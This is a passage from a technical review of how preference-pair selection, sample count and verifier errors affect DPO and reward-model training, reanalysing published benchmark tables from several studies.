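Outliers probably explain the harm better than reward position alone. The worst of 60 responses lies on average only 0.3 standard deviations below the position that worked best, yet rejecting it lowered performance by about 5 points. Suppose 199 responses to a prompt have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and one garbled response scores 15 below their mean. Max-min pairing rejects the garbled response. The outlier raises the batch's standard deviation to about 1.45, so the point two standard deviations below the mean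 falls at about −3, and the closest response is usually the worst of the ordinary ones. Xiao and colleagues sort responses only by score and don't describe their text, so nobody has checked how often this happens.

Pairs from the two extremes also give little information about the responses in between. Pukdee and colleagues analyse this trade-off between margin and coverage for reward models. Poor coverage can't be the main cause here, since pairs at two standard deviations cover the middle no better.

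### Best of many against worst of five

For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the highest-scoring of all n responses and rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random ones. They describe the worst of five as an effective stand-in for the response two standard deviations below the mean, but the match is loose. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution averages 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and it is more than two below the mean only 11 per cent of the time. An average of two below would require taking the worst of about 27.

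The mismatch probably does little harm, because the results vary little between those positions. The rule's main benefit is probably that it avoids outliers. With 400 samples, the worst response has a 1.25 per cent chance of being among the five.

With this rule, all four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, except that the instruction-tuned Llama dropped slightly between 100 and 200. Scores also rose and then levelled off when Xiao and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with a reward model called Skywork. More samples therefore help when they improve only the chosen response.

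The improvement is small for the resources it takes. The table compares results for the instruction-tuned Llama, using Meng and colleagues' published figures and Xiao and colleagues' reruns. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 harder technical questions, and a language model also judges the responses to these.

| Data and loss | n | Length-controlled (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
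| Max-min, DPO, weaker reward model (published) | 5 | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| Max-min, DPO (published) | 5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
| Max-min, SimPO (published) | 5 | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 |
| Max-min, DPO (rerun) | 5 | 45.2 | 47.9 | – |
| Max-min, DPO (rerun) | 400 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 34.5 |
| Max-min, SimPO (rerun) | 400 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 34.8 |
| Highest against 2 SD below mean, DPO | 400 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 37.3 |

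Xiao and colleagues present the last row as the result of their method, but its figures match those for pairs that reject the response two standard deviations below the mean, rather than the worst of five. Its 49.1 per cent is 3.9 points above their own five-sample run and 0.9 points above the published one, using 80 times as many responses per prompt. The two five-sample runs use nearly the same procedure but differ by 3 points, so the choice of baseline matters almost as much as the method.

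Other changes helped more at n = 5. When Meng and colleagues replaced their first reward model, PairRM, with ArmoRM, the DPO score rose by 7.9 points. Switching from DPO to SimPO then added another 5.5. However, much of that lead comes from shorter answers, and the 400-sample DPO model is ahead on the two measures without length control. A developer with five samples per prompt would probably gain more from a better reward model than from more samples.

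The SimPO rerun also suggests that the decline isn't limited to DPO. With max-min pairs from 400 samples, SimPO scored 44.6 per cent, 9 points below its published result with five samples. Part of that gap may again come from differences between the two teams' training runs.

A model can improve on chat benchmarks while getting worse at other tasks. In Meng and colleagues' experiments with ArmoRM, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 68.7 to 54.5 per cent after DPO and to 55.7 after SimPO. Adding an SFT term to SimPO raised accuracy to 64.1 per cent but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 53.7 to 41.4. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, GSM8K accuracy rose from 75.1 per cent before training to 77.3 after training with their rule and 200 samples.

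There seems to be no direct replication with newer models, so the evidence that max-min pairing gets worse as n increases comes from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all from 2023 and 2024, and one reward model.

### Whether the chosen response matters more

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that developers should worry mostly about the chosen response. They begin by deriving the model that minimizes the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws. Let w(y) be the probability that response y appears as the chosen one, and l(y) the probability that it appears as the rejected one. The ideal model is then

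p(y) ∝ q(y) · [w(y) / l(y)]^(1/β)

where q is the reference model and ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. If a response is almost never the chosen one, the ratio is tiny whether it makes up 20 or 40 per cent of the rejected responses. Changing the mix of bad responses therefore has little effect.

Pan and colleagues also infer that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become, citing the case where β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, so that p equals w. But developers usually set β to 0.1 or less, which makes the exponent at least 10. Suppose the reference model writes a good and a bad response equally often, and the good one makes up 60 per cent of the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones. With β = 0.1, the ideal model writes the good response 98 per cent of the time. In principle,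 then, DPO can produce a model much better than its chosen responses, as the delta learning hypothesis requires.

The formula doesn't predict the decline that Xiao and colleagues found. With max-min pairs, w/l rises with the reward score at every n, so the ideal model always shifts probability toward higher-scoring responses. The decline must arise because real training differs from this ideal, using a limited number of pairs and changing the probabilities of many responses at once.

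In another setup, the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model writes new rejected responses at every step. The gradient of the DPO loss has one term that raises log p(y⁺) and another that lowers log p(y⁻). When β is small, both terms have a weight close to β/2. The second term averages to zero over responses the model itself writes, because the model's probabilities always sum to one. This leaves the SFT gradient on the chosen responses, plus a small pull towards the reference model. In a test on UltraFeedback prompts, the model scored 37.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 after this form of DPO and 35.8 per cent after SFT on the same chosen responses, compared with 12.7 per cent before either.

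In their main experiment, Pan and colleagues collected five responses per prompt from several sources and ranked them with a reward model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of these responses and averaged three runs of each. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval scores for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts.

| Chosen | Rejected | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| fourth-best | worst | 25.8 |
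| third-best | worst | 26.7 |
| second-best | worst | 30.9 |
| best | worst | 36.5 |
| best | fourth-best | 34.5 |
| best | third-best | 34.2 |
| best | second-best | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response added 10.7 points to the score, while changing the rejected one moved it by at most 2.9. In a separate comparison that kept the chosen responses identical, swapping the rejected ones to widen the average margin added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

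The two sets of results are compatible, even though Xiao and colleagues found that the choice of rejected response changed the score by 20 points. Their largest effects came when the rejected response was either an outlier or almost as good as the chosen one. Pan and colleagues tested neither extreme because they had only five responses per prompt. Between the extremes, both teams found small effects. The worst of five was also the best choice of rejected response in the table above, which is consistent with max-min pairing working well at n = 5.

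The claim about chosen responses may depend on where those responses come from. Many of the chosen responses in Pan and colleagues' data came from other models, and plain SFT on them nearly tripled the AlpacaEval score. When a model trains on the best of its own samples, it has less to learn by imitation, and SFT on the winners alone barely improved the model in the BoNBoN experiments. The source of the rejected responses also mattered in Pan and colleagues' experiments. With the chosen responses unchanged, mixing in 10 per cent of rejected responses written by the model itself raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent, a larger gain than any change in the rejected response's rank produced.

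Reasoning tasks offer a clearer counterexample. Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on two datasets. In one, the chosen responses were DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions and the rejected responses were its incorrect ones. In the other, the chosen responses came from a much weaker 7-billion-parameter model and the rejected responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, regardless of correctness. The two datasets improved mathematical reasoning by similar amounts, even though SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made the trained model worse. If the quality of the chosen response were decisive, the DeepSeek-R1 dataset should have produced a much larger improvement.

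Lee and colleagues then kept the 3-billion-parameter model's solutions as the rejected ones and took the chosen ones from increasingly capable models. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but science and programming scores rose steadily. This doesn't settle the argument, because improving the chosen solutions also widened the gap between them and the rejected ones. The average gap grew from 0.96 to 2.08 on a five-point scale for how well each step follows from the previous one.

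Preference pairs that contrast a larger model with a smaller one can also do harm. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) preferred answers from a 7-billion-parameter search model over those from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. Training on these pairs lowered a stronger model's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points, possibly because the two smaller models had trained on tasks of different difficulty and so differed in more than quality.

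### Choosing rejects by likelihood

The most direct recent test of rejected responses uses their likelihood as well as their quality. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming problems. GPT-4o wrote all the chosen solutions, which had passed their tests, and every rejected solution had failed at least one. Within each model size, only the source of the rejected solutions changed.

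Rejected solutions from smaller models worked better than the trained model's own failures in all 18 combinations. For the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 59.7 to 63.3 per cent when the rejected solutions came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model instead of the 14-billion-parameter model's original version. Generating the smaller models' failures took between 1 and 50 per cent of the compute needed to generate the trained model's own.

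Cai and colleagues suspected that the model's own failures were too probable under the reference model, and were often near misses that shared most of their content with a correct solution. To test this without changing the source, they sampled eight failures per problem and selected either less or more probable ones. They kept only problems where the selected failures passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. Less probable rejects gave better models for every source, and the largest difference was 63.1 against 61.9 per cent. This adds to the doubts about Resonance's near misses.

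A useful rejected response apparently has to resemble an attempt at the task, not just be improbable. When Cai and colleagues used random text of matching length as the rejected response, the three larger models did about as well as they did with further SFT on the chosen solutions, so the rejected responses contributed almost nothing. Real failures from other problems worked better than random text at every model size, and so did the same failures with their code tokens shuffled. The lowest-scoring of several hundred responses may not resemble an attempt at the task, though nobody has tested this with a reward model's outliers.

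## What best-and-worst pairs teach a reward model

If a DPO model gets worse when its pairs come from larger batches, the cause could be the pairs themselves or a reward model that ranks some responses wrongly. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (May 2026), Pukdee and colleagues exclude the second cause by assuming that every label is right, and study how well a new reward model can learn the true ranking from best-of-n pairs. They find that a larger n makes the ranking easier to learn in one way and harder in another, so the best n depends on how many pairs a developer can collect. They measure only how accurately the reward models rank responses, and don't use them to train a language model.

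### The Bradley–Terry model and DPO

Reward models usually learn through the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies DPO and turns the gap between two scores into a chance of winning. Equal scores give each response a 50 per cent chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Developers typically take a fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to lower the average of this loss over all pairs:

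Reward-model loss = − log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

DPO minimizes the same loss with β log(p/q) in place of r. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any set of scores has an equivalent of this form. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO would therefore learn the same scores from a set of pairs as an ideal reward model.

A companion paper, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), derives those scores for the case where the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws. If w and l are again the probabilities that a response appears as the chosen and the rejected one, two responses a and b meet with a as the winner with probability w(a)l(b), and with b as the winner with probability w(b)l(a). Bradley–Terry sets the odds that a wins to exp(r(a) − r(b)), and this matches the data if

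r(y) = log[ w(y) / l(y) ] + a constant for the prompt

The same ratio appears in Pan and colleagues' formula for the ideal DPO model.

### The scores that best-of-n pairs imply

Suppose the chosen response is the best of n and the rejected one is a fresh draw from the base model. For long texts, the ratio w/l is then nF(y)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(y) is the chance that a fresh response scores no higher than y. The implied score is

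r(y) = (n − 1) log F(y) + constant

This score rises with F(y), so it keeps the true ranking. But it depends only on a response's rank within the base model's output, so two responses of very different quality get nearly the same score if the base model rarely writes anything of intermediate quality.

If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate batch of n, the score becomes

r(y) = (n − 1) log[ F(y) / (1 − F(y)) ] + constant

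The table shows the distance between some pairs of responses under each of the two formulas. Multiplying each figure by n − 1 gives the gap in score.

| Responses compared | Rejected: fresh draw | Rejected: worst of another batch |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile and median | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| Median and 90th percentile | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 90th and 99th percentile | 0.10 | 2.40 |

When the rejected responses are fresh draws, the reward model learns mostly to tell bad responses from middling ones. It gives good and excellent responses similar scores, which is a drawback if it will later be used to pick the best of many samples. When the rejected response is the worst of a batch, the reward model learns to separate responses about equally well at both ends of the quality range.

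The fresh-draw formula also gives the ideal DPO model if the samples came from the reference model. Setting β log(p/q) equal to the score makes p proportional to q(y) F(y)^((n − 1)/β), which is the best-of-k distribution with k = (n − 1)/β + 1. At β = 0.1, pairs built from the best of 4 would ideally produce a model whose responses are distributed like the best of 31 reference samples. Real DPO runs can fall well short, as the decline with max-min pairs at large n shows.

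Developers normally take the best and worst responses from the same batch. With correct labels, the better of two responses is then preferred in every comparison between them. Bradley–Terry gives a probability of 1 only when the gap in score is infinite, so no finite scores fit the data, and training keeps widening the gaps until some limit stops it. If the rejected response is instead drawn independently, it outranks the best of n with probability 1/(n + 1), which reverses the labels of 20 per cent of pairs at n = 4 and 6 per cent at n = 16. The reward model can learn from these reversals how large each gap should be.

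As n grows the reversals disappear, and the same-batch pairs come to resemble the independent ones. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores must stay within fixed bounds, the difference between the two fitted reward models shrinks at least as fast as 1/(n − 1) for best-against-random pairs, and exponentially for best-against-worst pairs. But they measure the difference over the training pairs, which at large n are mostly comparisons between extremes, so the result gives little information about how the two models would rank ordinary responses.

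The poor fit also makes the learned scores depend on how the developer samples. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves this in general for preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Changing n or the base model can change the best-fitting scores even if the true ranking stays the same. In their companion paper, Pukdee and colleagues warn that pairs made by editing the rejected response into the chosen one may also fit the Bradley–Terry model badly.

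### Wider margins and fewer comparisons in the middle

The margin between the implied scores of any two responses grows in proportion to n, plus a bounded remainder. For a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median, with fresh draws as the rejected responses, the main term is n log(0.9/0.5), which is 2.35 at n = 4 and 9.40 at n = 16. For long texts the remainder is −0.59, so the margins are 1.76 and 8.82. A reward model that misjudged the margin by 3 could put the two responses in the wrong order at n = 4 but not at n = 16.

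Raising n widens the margin between two responses most when a large share of the base model's outputs rank between them, and least when the two are nearly equal in rank.

A larger n also concentrates the comparisons on the extremes. Suppose a prompt has five possible responses, ranked from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the base model writes each 20 per cent of the time. The table shows which comparisons remain after discarding pairs of identical responses.

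| Pairing rule and comparison | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst: 5 with 1 | 10% | 31% | 94% |
| Best against worst: any two of 2, 3 and 4 | 30% | 13% | 0.03% |
| Best against random: 5 with 1 | 10% | 15% | 24% |
| Best against random: any two of 2, 3 and 4 | 30% | 23% | 1.8% |

At n = 2, the data cover all ten possible comparisons equally. At n = 16, best-against-worst pairs almost always show response 5 beating response 1, and only about one pair in 3,500 compares two of the middle responses. Best-against-random pairs include the middle responses more often, but nearly always as losers to response 5, so they don't show how the middle responses rank against each other. A real reward model can partly infer the missing comparisons because it learns from features that many responses share.

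*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, says that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn crude preferences about format or refusals and miss subtler ones about truthfulness. It also says that labels become noisy and expensive if the two responses are too similar.

Pukdee and colleagues measure coverage with a quantity they call connectivity. It compares how much two candidate reward models, f and g, disagree on the training pairs with how much they disagree on the test pairs:

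connectivity = the smallest possible value of [ average of (Δf − Δg)² over training pairs ] / [ average of (Δf − Δg)² over test pairs ]

Here Δf is the difference between the scores f gives the two responses in a pair, and the minimum is over all the candidates that training could produce. If two candidates agree on every training pair but disagree on the test pairs, connectivity is zero and we can't tell from the data which is right.

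For pairs with an independent rejected response, the two effects combine in a lower bound on test accuracy:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs whose margin is large enough) − D · C(m) / (n² k² λ)

C(m) measures how much the reward model could overfit m training pairs, and it falls as m grows. λ is the connectivity, k sets the threshold for a large enough margin, and D is a constant. A larger n reduces the error through n² but increases it through λ. When m is large, the error term is already small, so a wide margin can reduce it less.

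Connectivity fell as n rose when Pukdee and colleagues measured it, both on artificial data and on real prompts. The theory doesn't prove that coverage must keep falling, though, because its upper bounds on connectivity contain a term that doesn't shrink as n grows.

### Experiments with correct labels

In the artificial test, 16 items serve as both prompts and responses, and a small neural network defines the true scores. With few training pairs, larger values of n gave more accurate reward models. With 8,192 pairs or more, n = 2 matched or beat the larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it was about 10 percentage points more accurate than n = 8. The test weighted every possible comparison equally, which favours data with good coverage.

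For a more realistic test, Pukdee and colleagues sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the truth and trained a new reward model to recover the ranking those scores gave. Larger n again helped when there were few pairs. The new model was as accurate with 2,048 pairs at n = 16 as with 8,192 pairs at n = 2. Training at n = 16 required 32,768 sampled responses, compared with 16,384 at n = 2, but only a quarter as many prompts. Pairing the best response with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one when data were scarce, and the two methods performed similarly when data were plentiful.

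However, n = 2 never overtook the larger values on these prompts. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that coverage matters less here because the test doesn't weight all comparisons equally. Another possible reason is that they trained only a linear layer on a frozen language model. Once that layer has learned to rank the extremes, it has little freedom to change how it ranks the responses between them, so a reward model trained in full might need more coverage.

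The companion paper gives some evidence that coverage matters on real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same kind of linear scorer on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four scorers on UltraFeedback comparisons.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
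| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

SHP has the smallest margin but beats the two datasets that emphasize safety, probably because its comparisons are closer to those in the test. UltraFeedback does best, but it also has the advantage of matching the test data. Four datasets are too few to establish much, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF despite much lower connectivity.

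### Where the base model's responses should lie

Margins grow fastest where the base model writes many responses between the two being compared, so a developer can also improve the data by changing what the base model writes. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 512 best-against-random pairs at n = 4. Before selecting the pairs, they made responses in one 30-percentile band of quality either more or less common.

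On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring responses gave the clearest improvement, and adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced accuracy. A safety reward model mainly has to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, and mediocre responses fall between the two. Developers who collect new pairs from an already well-trained model could have a problem, since it may produce too few mediocre responses. Adding samples from an earlier version could help, but might also introduce the differences in style that Curci and colleagues found in pairs from two models.

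For the GSM8K mathematics problems, the important comparison is between a correct solution and a plausible wrong one. Accuracy rose with fewer medium-scoring responses and fell with more high-scoring ones. Most of the base model's responses already scored around 25, about the average for correct solutions in the test, while wrong solutions averaged about 15. Adding the highest-scoring responses therefore supplied no examples with scores between those two averages.

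The GSM8K test was easier than it might appear because Pukdee and colleagues kept only test pairs in which the correct solution scored at least 2 points higher than the wrong one. They did this because the reward model that supplied the true scores often rated wrong solutions above correct ones. The result doesn't show what happens on problems where that model scores the wrong answer higher.

### West-of-N and the choice of n

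Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) introduced best-and-worst pairs for training reward models in *West-of-N*. They trained a first preference model on half of a human-labelled dataset, sampled 64 responses to each remaining prompt, and used that model to pick the best and worst. They then trained a new reward model on equal numbers of human-labelled pairs and these synthetic ones. The table shows results on summaries of Reddit posts. For the last column, the new reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and a separately trained judge compared that summary with a single ordinary sample.

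| Synthetic pairs added | Accuracy on human preferences (%) | Win rate of selected summary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Two random responses | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| Best against random | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Best against worst | 72.5 | 90.4 |

The labels here came from a model that agreed with only 72.5 per cent of human preferences on this task. Two random responses are often close in quality, so such a model frequently puts them in the wrong order. The best and worst of 64 responses are much harder to confuse. This probably explains why pairs at n = 2 did harm here but worked well when Pukdee and colleagues used correct labels.

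In Pace and colleagues' experiments, the benefit kept growing up to n = 64, without the decline that Xiao and colleagues later found when training with DPO. Unusually bad responses may be more useful for training a reward model than for DPO, because the reward model might have to score some during reinforcement learning. But removing the pairs that the language model was least likely to write improved the reward model's picks. Pace and colleagues also used their reward models to train language models. When GPT-4 compared the summaries, the model trained with West-of-N did better than one whose reward model had learned from the full set of human labels.

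Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large n when labels are scarce, and a small n with more prompts when labels are cheap. Whether a large n saves money depends on how many comparisons each best-and-worst pair takes. They estimate that finding the best of n responses takes about log₂ n pairwise comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes n − 1 comparisons in total, or 15 at n = 16. Finding both the best and the worst takes 22 if the first-round losers play a second tournament, as in *West-of-N*. The 2,048 best-and-worst pairs at n = 16 would then require about 45,000 human judgements, compared with 8,192 for the equally accurate set at n = 2.

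Wide sampling therefore makes most sense when prompts are scarce, or when people can quickly pick out the best and worst responses, as they might with images. With an automatic scorer and plenty of prompts, narrow sampling takes less compute, provided the scorer can reliably tell two ordinary responses apart. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that two random responses to the same prompt are often too similar to tell apart reliably, and that comparing responses to different prompts can help.

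A developer who has scored a large batch can use more than one pair from it. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) trained scorers on 800 prompts with between 2 and 512 scored responses each. The pairwise method used every pair of responses to a prompt when there were up to 32 responses (496 pairs), and a random selection of pairs when there were more. With 64 or more responses per prompt, it chose better responses than the comparison method under all three reward models tested. The experiment did not train a scorer on only the best and worst responses, so the value of the extra pairs is still unknown.

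## Wrong labels and the number of samples in mathematics training

Pukdee and colleagues assumed that every label was right. In mathematics training, the label usually comes from an exact checker, which a response can pass by luck. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mining or Synthesis?* that a larger n makes this worse, because it produces more responses that pass the checker without solving the problem. Their account of the data is largely convincing, but their training results support it much less. Models trained with n = 16 and n = 2 scored about a point apart, and the difference was not always in the predicted direction.

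### How often an accepted solution is wrong

Let a be the probability that the model solves a problem correctly, and e the probability that the checker accepts a wrong response. Suppose the checker never refuses a correct one. Correct responses then make up a share a of everything the model writes, and wrong responses that pass make up a share (1 − a)e. The chance that an accepted solution is wrong is

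P(wrong | accepted) = (1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

With e at 5 per cent, the share of accepted responses that are wrong is about 5 per cent for a problem that the model solves half the time, 31 per cent for one it solves one time in ten, and 71 per cent for one it solves one time in fifty. The checker is equally reliable in all three cases, but on the hardest problem the model produces 49 wrong responses for every right one.

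The formula doesn't contain n, but n still matters because it determines which problems enter the dataset. A hard problem rarely yields an accepted response in two attempts, so it rarely supplies a preference pair. The table shows the expected results for a hypothetical set of 300 problems, 100 at each of these solve rates.

| | n = 2 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from problems solved half the time | 50 | 100 |
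| Pairs from problems solved one time in ten | 25 | 92 |
| Pairs from problems solved one time in fifty | 13 | 68 |
| All pairs | 88 | 260 |
| Pairs with a wrong chosen solution | 19 (22%) | 82 (31%) |

Sampling more responses per problem more than quadruples the number of chosen solutions that are wrong, but it also raises the number that are right from about 70 to about 180. Rao and colleagues emphasize the increase in wrong solutions.

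The proof concerns problems whose first accepted response comes on attempt n. If we estimate the checker's pass rate on such a problem as 1/n, the formula for the share of wrong solutions reduces to (n − 1)e/(1 − e), up to a maximum of 1. When e is 5 per cent, the share is 5 per cent at n = 2, 37 per cent at n = 8 and 79 per cent at n = 16. A more careful version averages over possible solve rates, and the share still rises with n.

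To test this, Rao and colleagues sampled up to eight responses per problem from Qwen3-8B and grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected response. Three reviewers with doctorates in mathematics examined 100 accepted responses from each group, without knowing which group a response came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each group. The table gives the percentage of accepted responses that each reviewer failed.

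| Reviewer | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

All three rows rise, as predicted. With 100 responses per group, the human figures have a standard error of about 5 points, so the rise from 28 to 49 per cent is unlikely to be chance. But it is much more gradual than the formula implies. A figure of 28 per cent at two attempts corresponds to an e of about 22 per cent, which would give a share of 100 per cent from the fifth attempt onwards. One reason for the difference is probably that a problem first solved on the sixth attempt often has a better than one in six chance of being solved on any given attempt. Another is that e varies between problems, because some answers are easier to guess.

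These figures also count responses that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. The language models were instructed to fail such responses, and the mathematicians' high figures suggest that they did the same. In one printed example, the task is to find 1/b, where b is the decimal part of √2. A Llama response calculates 2.42, breaks down into strings of unrelated words, and ends with 2.414. The checker accepts it because 2.414 is close to the reference answer, √2 + 1.

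### Correcting failed attempts

Rao and colleagues propose PACE, a method that samples only two responses per problem. If one is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary preference pair. If both are right, PACE skips the problem. If both are wrong, the model receives a failed attempt and the reference answer, then writes a new solution. This replaces the extra sampling that a larger n would require.

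A filter then removes the final answer from the new solution and has the model work it out again from the remaining reasoning. If the model's answer matches the reference, the new solution becomes the chosen response. The more probable of the two failed attempts becomes the rejected response, which is the opposite of what worked best in Cai and colleagues' programming experiments.

The filter is meant to prevent the faulty reasoning that Singh and colleagues got when they tried STaR's hints, but it checks only whether the reasoning leads to the answer. One correction that Rao and colleagues print has |−1 + 2i| instead of |2 − i|. Both equal √5, so the error doesn't change the answer.

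Filtering the corrections raised PACE's average accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B from 21.0 to 22.2 per cent. Without the filter, PACE did slightly worse than ordinary DPO with n = 2 and no corrections, which reached 21.7 per cent. When the model wrote corrections from the reference answer alone, without seeing its failed attempt, accuracy was only 18.0 per cent.

### What the training runs show

In the main experiments, Rao and colleagues ran four rounds of sampling and DPO, each with 40,000 problems. In the ordinary runs, they paired a random accepted response with a random rejected one. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

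| Model and data | Before | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 5,000 pairs each | – | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one round | – | 33.7 | 34.5 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 34.1 |

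Accuracy falls as n rises only in the first row, and the drop is one point. On Qwen3-4B, n = 16 has the highest score of all, and on Qwen3-0.6B accuracy rises at every step and ends 2.2 points above PACE. The smallest model trained on 7,500 easier problems, which probably produced fewer lucky guesses. In a separate run with reasoning mode on, its accuracy peaked at n = 8, and PACE matched that peak.

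The second row is the best test of the claim about data quality. If lucky guesses did serious damage, 5,000 pairs from n = 16 should produce a worse model than 5,000 pairs from n = 2. Rao and colleagues write that accuracy declines at n = 16 in this test, but in their figures it rises by 0.1 points.

The decline in the first row therefore probably has more to do with the amount of training. At n = 16, the Llama run had 16,241 pairs, compared with 5,246 at n = 2, so it took about three times as many steps. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.0071, compared with 0.0031. After the first round it scored 21.5 per cent, compared with 19.8 for PACE, so a developer who planned only one round would have got a better model from n = 16. By the fourth round it had slipped to 20.7, while PACE had climbed to 22.2.

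Rao and colleagues offer a second argument against wide sampling, which would hold even with a perfect checker. Raising the solve rate on a problem from a to a target t requires a KL divergence of at least

t log(t/a) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − a))

For a target of 90 per cent, the required shift is 0.37 if the model already solves the problem half the time, and 2.18 if it solves it one time in sixteen. The size of the shift depends on how hard the problem is for the model, not on how the developer obtained the solution. PACE generates corrections for problems on which both attempts failed, so learning to solve those problems also requires a large shift.

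The case for a small n is stronger on speed. Processing each problem took four to five times as long with n = 16 as with PACE, and n = 2 was at least as fast as PACE on all three larger models.

### One reference answer in five replaced by zero

Rao and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B after replacing 20 per cent of the reference answers with "0". This is a demanding test because every false label rewards the same easy guess. If few true answers are 0, answering "0" is marked correct about 20 per cent of the time, while an attempt to solve the problem is marked correct with probability 0.8a, where a is the probability that the attempt is right. Guessing "0" is therefore rewarded more often on any problem that the model solves less than a quarter of the time.

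| | n = 2 | n = 16 | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after round 1 (%) | 20.0 | 19.5 | 18.3 |
| Accuracy after round 2 (%) | 19.1 | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| Accuracy after round 3 (%) | 16.8 | 20.8 | 20.1 |
| Accuracy after round 4 (%) | 12.7 | 19.1 | 20.4 |
| Corrupted problems with a matching response (%) | 4.3 | 28.1 | 4.9 |
| Training pairs | 3,722 | 14,823 | 5,317 |

As predicted, at least one response matched the false label far more often at n = 16 than at n = 2, but the n = 16 model still finished 6.4 points above the n = 2 model. Wrong labels lowered the score by 1.6 points at n = 16, 1.8 points with PACE and 9.0 points at n = 2, compared with the runs on clean labels.

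The match rates also make the difference in data quality look larger than it was. At n = 16, 28.1 per cent of the 8,000 corrupted problems yielded false pairs, which made up about 2,250 pairs, or 15 per cent of the dataset. At n = 2, there were about 345 false pairs, or 9 per cent of the dataset. Problems with correct labels yielded about 12,600 pairs at n = 16, compared with about 3,400 at n = 2.

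Rao and colleagues blame the collapse at n = 2 on a shortage of data. This seems unlikely, because corruption reduced the number of pairs by only 12 per cent, and a similar number was enough when the labels were clean. They report no repeat runs for this test, so the collapse could be partly due to chance.

### How often real verifiers err

The harm from wrong labels depends on how often a verifier errs and in which direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors, mostly in online reinforcement learning. The table shows some of the error rates it reports.

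| Verifier | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model as judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Reward model for mathematics (AceMath-7B) | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak judge with a medical marking scheme | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak judge with a science marking scheme | 19.8% | 4.4% |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, often because of formatting or notation. According to Gupta and Joshi, an audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5 per cent were correct. Another study tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were all equivalent to the reference answer. The strictest accepted 53.8 per cent and the most lenient 95.2 per cent.

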